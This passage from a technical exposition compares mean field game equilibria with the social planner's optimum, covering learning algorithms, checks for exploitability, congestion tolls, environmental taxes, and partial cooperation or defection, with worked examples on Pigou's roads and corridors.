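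Their idea was that the relative speed of the two updates decides which problem the program solves. If the density changes slowly, the table has time to become a best response to an almost fixed crowd, as in the game. If it changes quickly, it keeps up with every change of the rule, as in the planner's problem. The game's need for a slow density fits Garrido-Merchán's general warning in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that an agent learning by itself faces an ordinary decision problem only while the others keep their behavior fixed.

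Update speed alone can't separate the two solutions. With one table and one density, both updates stop when the table is a best response to the density and the density is the one that the table's rule produces. These are the conditions for an equilibrium, and they don't depend on how fast either update runs.

To find the planner's optimum, the algorithm has to compute Q(x,a) using the density that would result if *everybody* in state x took action a. The 2020 paper already had this density in its equation for the planner. While proving convergence, Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues found in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms* (2023) that the algorithm has to keep a separate density for every state-action pair, so they replaced the single algorithm with two. With 20 states and 5 actions, the planner's version simulates 100 paths and estimates 100 densities, while the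 game's version needs one of each.

The original version approximated the optimum in experiments, probably because a fast density estimate follows the agent's own recent moves, so the agent's action affects the crowd it meets. An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, also remark that the algorithm doesn't explicitly contain the difference between the two backward equations. They prove convergence for fixed update speeds in any ratio, with bounds that depend on both speeds, whereas the 2023 proof covers only ratios that go to zero or infinity.

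Fouque, Laurière and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control*, extend the method to continuous positions and actions. An *actor* network represents the rule and a *critic* network estimates the cost still to come, which makes three speeds:

| | Fastest | Middle | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Critic | Actor | Density |
| Planner | Density | Critic | Actor |

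For the planner's problem, the algorithm divides positions and actions into bins, with a density and a critic for each bin. In a two-dimensional test, it recovered the optimal density much more accurately than the earlier version without bins. The convergence proofs assume that each stage of learning has a single stable limit and that the planner's problem has only one solution. They also assume a critic that is linear in its parameters, so they don't fully cover the neural networks that people use in practice.

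Fouque and colleagues also study many large groups that cooperate internally and compete with one another. This setting would suit a market with many delivery companies.

Carmona and Laurière's 2026 book describes a more direct way to compute the optimum. It treats the whole density as the state and a rule for the entire crowd as the action, so the program no longer has to calculate what would happen if everybody in one state deviated. This requires a much larger table. If shares can vary in steps of 0.1, three states allow 66 different densities, but ten states allow 92,378.

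### Checking which solution one has

An iteration can stop changing without having solved either problem, and even if it has solved one, the lack of change doesn't show which. With w = 0.01, each round moves the density m by only 1% of its difference from m̂, so the program should measure that difference before mixing the two.

To test whether a computed solution is an equilibrium, one calculates the gain from one agent's best deviation, the same quantity that measures the temptation to leave the planner's optimum. This gain, often called *exploitability*, is zero at an equilibrium and positive otherwise.

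To test whether a solution is an optimum, one can change the rule slightly for everybody, recompute the density and compare total costs. At an optimum, the total cost doesn't change to first order in any direction. Testing a few directions can miss an error, but the planner's adjoint u can be used to check them all at once, since ∂L/∂a + ∇u has to be zero wherever there are people.

The spreading crowd from the hand-solved example has known values for all of these checks:

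| | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one agent's best deviation | 0 | 0.146 |
| Change in total cost if everyone moves 1% farther | −0.0013 | +0.00003 |
| Change in total cost if everyone moves 1% less far | +0.0013 | +0.00003 |
| Total cost | −0.669 | −0.779 |
| Standard deviation at the end | 1.315 | 1.851 |

A program should reproduce both columns before anyone trusts it on a case without a known answer. The test case needs two clearly different solutions, because otherwise a program that left out E by mistake could still pass, as it would with a logarithmic crowding cost.

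The planner's total cost must also never exceed the game's. If it does, the planner's program has a bug, has stopped too early, or has found a local optimum. A lower cost is weaker evidence that the program is correct, because many suboptimal rules also have a lower total cost than the equilibrium.

An exploitability that looks negligible can accompany a visible error in the density, because exploitability shrinks faster than the error. In the corridor, a forecast share of 0.6 gives an exploitability of 0.09 and a share of 0.51 gives 0.0009, so an error one tenth as large gives an exploitability one hundredth as large. Total cost near an optimum behaves the same way.

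### When there are several solutions

If effort and crowding are separate, the equilibrium is unique when f increases with the density. The planner's optimum is unique when m·f(m) is strictly convex, because the effort cost is already convex in m and z. (A terminal cost that depends on the crowd has to meet similar conditions.)

The planner's condition is the stricter one if f stays finite as the density m goes to zero. The curve m·f(m) then starts at the origin, and f(m) is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve at m. If the curve is convex, this slope never decreases as m grows.

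The cost f = 1 − e^(−m) meets only the game's condition. Here m is mass per unit length, so it can exceed 1. The derivative of f is e^(−m), which is always positive. But the second derivative of m·f(m) is

(2 − m)·e^(−m),

which is negative where the density exceeds 2. Once a place is packed, further people hardly raise anyone's cost, because it is already close to its maximum of 1.

Suppose the crowd chooses between two corridors, each 0.1 long, and spreads evenly within each. The two densities always add up to 10, and moving costs nothing.

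| Density in the first corridor | Density in the second | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.984 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.984 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.963 |

The only equilibrium is the even split, because under any other split people would move to the emptier corridor. The planner has two optima, each with about a tenth of the people in one corridor and the rest in the other. Compared with the even split, these optima greatly benefit the few people in the emptier corridor and barely hurt the many in the crowded one.

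The even split also passes the derivative test. The external cost is the same in both corridors, so small shifts have no first-order effect, but the total cost is at a local *maximum*. A program computing the planner's solution would stay at the even split if it started there, so it helps to also try larger changes and start from several densities. If moving takes effort, the effort cost may still leave the planner with a single optimum, but convexity no longer guarantees it.

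With two optima, agents also need to know which one to follow. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a group with a shared goal as a single planner preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of several best plans each member will choose. If half the crowd follows each plan here, the result is the even split.

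## Tolls and other ways to move an equilibrium towards the optimum

The game's backward equation lacks the external cost term E. A planner who can't give orders can add it as a charge. Solve the planner's problem first, and let E°(t,x) be the external cost at the optimum. Then charge everyone who is at x at time t the amount E°(t,x) per unit of time, plus E°_T(x) at the end. To an agent, this *toll* is one more cost that depends on time and place, so the game's backward equation becomes

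∂u/∂t + νΔu + H(x,m,∇u) + E° = 0, with u(T,x) = g(x,m(T)) + E°_T(x).

If the crowd follows the optimal density m°, the tolled agent's backward equation is the same as the planner's, so the planner's adjoint u solves it. Agents determine their best action from the slope of u in the same way the planner does, so the planner's rule is a best response to m°. Since that rule also produces m°, the social optimum is an equilibrium of the game with tolls.

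On Pigou's roads, half the drivers use the first road at the optimum, and one more driver there adds 1/2 to the others' total cost. With a toll of 1/2, the first road costs m + 1/2 and the second still costs 1, so drivers settle at the optimum, m = 1/2.

For a crowding cost c·m^k, the toll is k·c·m^k, with m at its optimal value. Suppose the travel time on the first road is m⁴. The planner sets 5m⁴ = 1, which gives m = 0.669 and a travel time of 0.2. The toll is 4 · 0.2 = 0.8, so travel time plus toll on the first road is again 1.

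Some tolls are payments to the agent. In the spreading crowd, where people benefit from distance, the planner would pay 0.25 s² per unit of time to an agent at distance s from the average.

### Fixed and responsive tolls

The toll above is fixed in advance. A planner could instead charge E at the current density, which on Pigou's first road means a toll of m. Both tolls lead to the optimum if the planner has predicted conditions correctly. If the second road turns out to take more or less time than the expected 1, the average travel times are:

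| Time on the second road | No toll | Toll fixed at 0.5 | Toll equal to m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The fixed toll does almost as well for moderate errors. In the last row it drives everybody off the first road and achieves nothing.

*From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) proves that the responsive toll works in a moving crowd with noise and quadratic effort. The proof assumes that costs are smooth, that the planner's system has only one solution, and that an agent's first-order conditions are enough to identify its best response. The game with this toll is a potential game, in which the equilibrium minimises a single function, the planner's total cost.

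However, an equilibrium of such a game only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum of the total cost. If that cost isn't convex, there may be equilibria that aren't optimal. Fujishima finds this for drivers who value time differently. Under the responsive toll, every social optimum is an equilibrium, but a worse outcome may be one too, and traffic that starts near that outcome can stay there.

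In the example of two corridors with crowding cost 1 − e^(−m), responsive and fixed tolls lead to different equilibria. Without tolls, the even split is the only equilibrium, while the planner has two optima, each with densities of about 1 and 9. With a responsive toll, the even split and both optima are equilibria, but the even split is unstable because a few extra people in one corridor lower its cost including the toll, which attracts more. Tolls fixed at their values at one optimum leave that optimum as the only equilibrium, because the private cost still rises with density and the tolls don't change with it.

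The fixed toll there is 0.37 in the emptier corridor and 0.001 in the more crowded one. A planner who mistakenly computed the toll at the even split would charge the same in both corridors and keep the crowd at the worst of the three.

Responsive tolls also make people react more strongly to the crowd. In the corridor with a door at each end, people who acted on yesterday's crowding doubled any error each day. A fixed toll doesn't change this, but if people also act on yesterday's responsive toll, the error quadruples each day. An operator of responsive tolls may therefore have to adjust them gradually.

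### Charging for a place, not for speed

Even where crowding makes movement more costly, E doesn't depend on the payer's own speed. The operator should therefore charge everyone at the same place and time the same amount per unit of time, including people who are standing still.

For the steady stream of people in a corridor with the hall's costs, the planner's optimum is a density of 2.37 and a speed of 0.922. At that density, a person who pays no toll would walk at 0.634. The correct toll is about 1.12 per unit of time, added to the existing cost of 1 per unit of time. This makes it more expensive to spend time in the corridor, so the speed that minimises a person's cost rises to exactly 0.922.

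Suppose the operator instead charges each person 53% of their own effort cost. Someone walking at 0.922 would still pay 1.12, but could now pay less by slowing down. The best speed at that density falls to 0.51, which is even slower than without a toll.

### What the planner must know

To set a fixed toll, the planner has to solve the whole control problem in advance, which requires knowing the initial density, everyone's costs and how people move. A responsive toll can require much less information. For a crowding cost c·m^k, the toll is k times the crowding cost that people currently bear. If delay grows with the fourth power of traffic and drivers are losing 5 minutes, the toll should be worth 20 minutes to them. The operator doesn't need to know where drivers come from or where they are going.

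This shortcut relies on drivers being identical. If drivers value time differently, the external cost depends on who is on each road. Fujishima notes that the planner must observe the state of the population to apply the responsive toll. In that model, the state includes the number of drivers of each type on each route, which a traffic counter doesn't measure.

A hard capacity limit requires an additional price. In *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, travellers choose among destinations and use shared resources such as landing slots for small aircraft. The optimum becomes an equilibrium if the price of each resource is its external delay cost plus a capacity price, which is zero unless the resource is full. The capacity price can be money or time spent in a queue.

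Tolls and queues affect choices in the same way, but time spent queuing is lost. On Pigou's roads, a half-unit wait at the entrance to the first road would also split the drivers evenly, but every trip would still take one unit of time.

### Where the money goes

A toll of 1/2 on Pigou's first road lowers the average travel time from 1 to 0.75, but the toll alone leaves drivers no better off. Those on the first road travel for 0.5 and pay a toll of 0.5, and the others travel for 1. The operator collects the whole gain as revenue, which averages 0.25 per driver. If the operator returns 0.25 to every driver, everyone's cost falls to 0.75.

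The refund must not depend on the route. Giving the money back only to people who paid the toll would cancel the toll, and they would all return to the first road.

The operator could also charge 0.25 on the first road and pay 0.25 to each driver on the second. Tolls affect route choice only through the difference between the roads, and with this version the operator collects nothing overall. But if some people could stay at home instead, paying drivers to use the second road might attract trips that aren't worth making.

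Carmona and colleagues also construct a different adjustment, which gives an agent the same expected remaining cost as under the planner at every time and position. But agents generally don't move as they would under the planner, so this adjustment doesn't produce the optimal density.

### Drivers who value time differently

Suppose half the drivers value a unit of time at 1 and the other half at 3. If a share m of drivers use the first road, it takes time m and the second takes 0.5 + (1 − m), so each road slows as more drivers use it. Without a toll, both roads take 0.75. A planner who minimises the total money value of travel time puts all the drivers who value time at 3 on the first road and the rest on the second. The first road then takes 0.5 and the second takes 1. A toll of 1 on the first road produces this split.

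| Cost per driver, including the toll | Low value of time | High value of time |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Toll of 1, operator keeps the money | 1 | 2.5 |
| Toll of 1, equal refund to everyone | 0.5 | 2 |

Both groups lose if the operator keeps the money, and both gain if everyone gets an equal refund. If the operator spends the revenue on something that benefits only one group, the other loses.

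The average travel time is 0.75 with or without the toll, so the entire gain comes from giving the faster road to the people who would pay more for it, while the others travel for longer. This is an improvement if the high-value drivers are ambulance crews or plumbers on a job. If they are just richer, it is less clear that the planner should count an hour of their time as three. The pricing results in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* don't settle this question, because they cover only the special case in which everybody's delay has the same weight and people differ only in how much they value each destination.

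### A tax on using up the environment

Augeraud, Ghilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policies for Environmental Assets under Spatial Heterogeneity and Global Awareness*, derive an explicit corrective tax in a dynamic model. Each of N locations has an environmental asset Q, such as a forest. It regenerates at a constant rate, suffers local and global shocks, and shrinks as the location consumes a fraction a of it per unit of time. The location maximises its discounted utility, which at each moment is

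ln(aQ) + θ·ln Q + η·ln(geometric mean of all locations' assets).

The weight θ expresses how much people care about their own environment and η how much they care about everyone's. With ρ as the discount rate and the same θ and η everywhere, the consumption rates are

a = ρ/(1 + θ + η/N) in the game, and a = ρ/(1 + θ + η) for the planner.

With many locations, η/N vanishes. Each location cares about the global environment but can hardly affect it, so its concern doesn't change its behaviour.

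The corrective tax subtracts τa from utility, where τ = (η − η/N)/ρ. If η varies by location, the first η is the average over all locations and the second is the location's own value. The numerator is the harm per unit of time that a small proportional loss of one location's asset does to the other locations. The loss is permanent in this model, so dividing by ρ gives the present value of the harm. The tax therefore charges for all future harm at the moment of consumption, whereas a road toll charges for delay as it occurs.

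For example, let ρ = 0.04 per year, θ = 1 and η = 2, with a very large number of locations. In the game each location consumes 2% of its asset a year, and the planner would choose 1%. The tax is τ = 50, which lowers the rate to 1/(50 + 50), or 1%.

Augeraud and colleagues restrict τ to values below 1, as one would for a percentage, but their formula easily gives larger values. The restriction is unnecessary because τ is a charge in units of utility.

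They also give a formula for the loss at the equilibrium. With these numbers, moving to the planner's rate is worth 0.31 units of utility a year to each location, as much as a permanent 36% increase in consumption. But each location pays 0.5 units a year in tax, so, as on Pigou's roads, the taxpayers are worse off unless they get some of the tax back.

### A charge based on logarithms

In Tanaka, Nekouei and Johansson (2018), *Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Road Traffic Games*, a traffic operator chooses a reference share R for each road leaving an intersection. If a share q of the drivers at the intersection takes the road, each of them pays

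c·log(q/R),

where c is a positive constant. The charge is positive on a road that is busier than its reference and becomes a payment to the driver on a quieter one. With two roads, references of 1/2 and actual shares of 70% and 30%, drivers on the busy road pay 0.34c and those on the quiet one receive 0.51c. The average charge is 0.08c, and in a large population it is never negative.

An extra driver on a road raises the charge for the others on that road and lowers it for drivers who leave the same intersection by other roads. These changes cancel, so the charge has no external cost of its own, and the equilibrium therefore minimises the sum of travel costs and charges. Tanaka and colleagues can compute this equilibrium with one backward pass of linear equations and no forward pass, because the charge depends on the shares at each intersection and not on how many drivers arrive there.

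In their simulation, drivers all start from the same cell and take 70 steps to cross a grid of 100 cells with obstacles. The reference spreads drivers evenly over the neighbouring cells. Most drivers take the shortest path when c = 0.1, and more take longer paths when c = 1.

This charge pulls drivers towards the reference. Unlike the earlier tolls, it doesn't correct a congestion cost, because travel costs in the model are fixed regardless of traffic. Tanaka and colleagues leave open how to choose the reference. Tanaka and Nekouei (2019), in *Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Traffic Routing Games*, acknowledge that the cost structure is restrictive. The operator must also count the drivers on every road at every step.

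An operator can still use the formula to correct real congestion, but the reference should differ from the desired traffic. On Pigou's roads with c = 1, a reference of 50% for the first road leaves 60% of drivers there. To get 50%, the operator has to set the reference at 38%. Drivers on the first road then pay 0.28 and those on the second receive 0.22. The gap between the two roads is 0.5, which equals Pigou's toll.

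### Counting part of the external cost

A planner may have to introduce a toll gradually, or people may care somewhat about others without any toll. Carmona and colleagues describe both situations with *λ-interpolated games*. In these, each agent minimises

(1 − λ)·J(α; m) + λ·J(α; M(α)),

and in equilibrium m is the density that the chosen rule produces. The first part takes the crowd as given, and the second lets the crowd change with the rule. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary game, and at λ = 1 it is the planner's problem. In between, the backward equation contains λE, so the equilibrium conditions are the same as with a responsive toll at a fraction λ of its full value.

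On Pigou's roads, drivers compare m + λm with 1, which gives m = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Share on the first road | Average travel time | Part of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 0.571 | 0.755 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100% |

A quarter of the full toll achieves almost two thirds of the gain. The total cost is nearly flat close to the optimum, so the last part of the toll contributes little. A planner who is unsure of the right toll or expects opposition to it loses little by setting it somewhat too low.

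Carmona and colleagues prove that if the private cost rises with crowding, in the same sense that makes the game's equilibrium unique, the total cost never rises as λ increases. For convex costs that depend on the distance between agents, they also prove that the equilibrium is unique for every λ and changes continuously with λ. Raising λ in small steps then never causes a sudden jump in behaviour, as it could if the equilibrium were not unique.

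Cao, Laurière and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Mean Field Control Games with Moment Interactions*, solved a linear-quadratic example of partial cooperation. The population consists of infinitely many groups that cooperate internally and compete with one another. Every agent starts at 1, and its position fluctuates in proportion to its size. The running cost is

a² + ½(X − b)² + ½b²,

where the benchmark b is (1 − λ) times the population's average plus λ times the group's own average. An agent thus wants to be near the benchmark, and everyone is better off if the benchmark is near zero. At λ = 0 no group can move the benchmark, so none of them tries.

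The pure game's cost is about 8% above the optimum, a ratio of 1.081. As λ rises, the ratio declines smoothly to 1. It is about 1.017 at λ = 0.5, so half-cooperation again removes most of the loss. The average position also falls further as λ rises, and by their equations it ends at 0.91 for λ = 0, 0.81 for λ = 0.5 and 0.73 for λ = 1.

Here λ mixes two averages inside the cost, whereas Carmona and colleagues mix two total costs. The two methods give the same equations for the average in this example, but need not in other models.

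### Correcting one external cost out of two

Cao and colleagues' other experiment shows that partial cooperation can also do harm. Firms start with a performance gap and choose how fast to close it. They are compared with others on both the size of the gap and how fast they close it, and each comparison has its own λ.

| Counts its effect on the average gap | Counts its effect on the average adjustment | Total cost divided by the optimum |
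|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.007 |
| Yes | No | about 1.16 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

In the pure game, each firm ignores the benefit to others of a smaller average gap, which makes it adjust too little. It also ignores much of the cost to others of a faster average adjustment, which makes it adjust too much. The two errors almost cancel. If a firm takes full account of the gap but counts only two fifths of the marginal cost of a faster average adjustment, it adjusts too much.

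A road toll that accounts for delay could still leave people worse off than no toll if drivers divert to streets where they cause more accidents.

### When some agents abandon the optimum

Suppose instead that a planner has persuaded everybody to follow the optimal rule α°, and then a share p of the population starts to act in its own interest. The others keep to α°, although it was designed for a crowd in which everyone complies. Carmona and colleagues call the outcome a *p-partial equilibrium*. The density is

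m = p·m̂ + (1 − p)·m°,

where m̂ is the density of the defectors, and their rule minimises J(α; m) with this mixture held fixed. At p = 1 this is the ordinary game. As p goes to zero, it describes one agent that is tempted to leave the optimum.

On Pigou's roads, the remaining followers toss a coin and every defector takes the first road, so m = (1 + p)/2.

| Share p of defectors | Defector's time | Follower's expected time | Average |
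|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.766 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.813 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1 | no followers | 1 |

Until half the population has defected, defectors travel for less time than they would if everyone complied. Beyond that point, even defectors travel for longer than under full compliance, but none of them gains by switching back because followers travel for longer still.

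Carmona and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the private cost rises with crowding. Each p then has exactly one p-partial equilibrium, and the costs change continuously with p. A lone defector's cost is at most the optimal cost, and an agent's cost in the pure game is at least the optimal cost, so at some share p* the defectors' cost equals the optimal cost. If a lone defector strictly gains, then defectors whose share is below the smallest such p* are free riders, who benefit from the restraint of others.

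Their worked example has agents that move according to dX = a dt + dW and pay

½(X² + a²) per unit of time, plus ½(X − q·x̄)² at the end,

where x̄ is the crowd's average position at time T. They show the costs only in graphs, but their formulas are easy to evaluate. Take q = −1, so that agents want to end up on the opposite side of zero from the average, with T = 1 and everyone starting at 1:

| Share p of defectors | Defector's cost | Follower's cost |
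|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1.066 | 1.088 |
| 0.2 | 1.078 | 1.097 |
| 0.4 | 1.088 | 1.105 |
| 1 | 1.113 | no followers |

Here free riding pays until about 40% have defected. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should avoid the paper's first formula for the game's average position, which contains the factor 1 − qT. It gives a final average of 0.184, but the equations it comes from give 0.257, as does a later formula in the paper.)

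The defectors don't need to know p to reach this equilibrium. In the process Carmona and colleagues describe, defectors respond in each round to the crowd they last saw, and more followers may defect. In the example, |q|(1 − e^(−2T))/2 is 0.43, and the process converges if this value is below 1. If 10% of the remaining followers defect in each of five rounds and then defection stops, 41% have left, which is just enough to remove the advantage of free riding.

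Cooperation based on goodwill therefore relies on the restraint of others, which a toll makes unnecessary. With λ = 0.5, everyone on Pigou's roads counts half the external cost, and the average time is 0.778. If half the people cooperate fully and half not at all, the average is 0.813, and the cooperators have longer trips than the defectors. With the full toll, following the planner's rule costs no more than any alternative.
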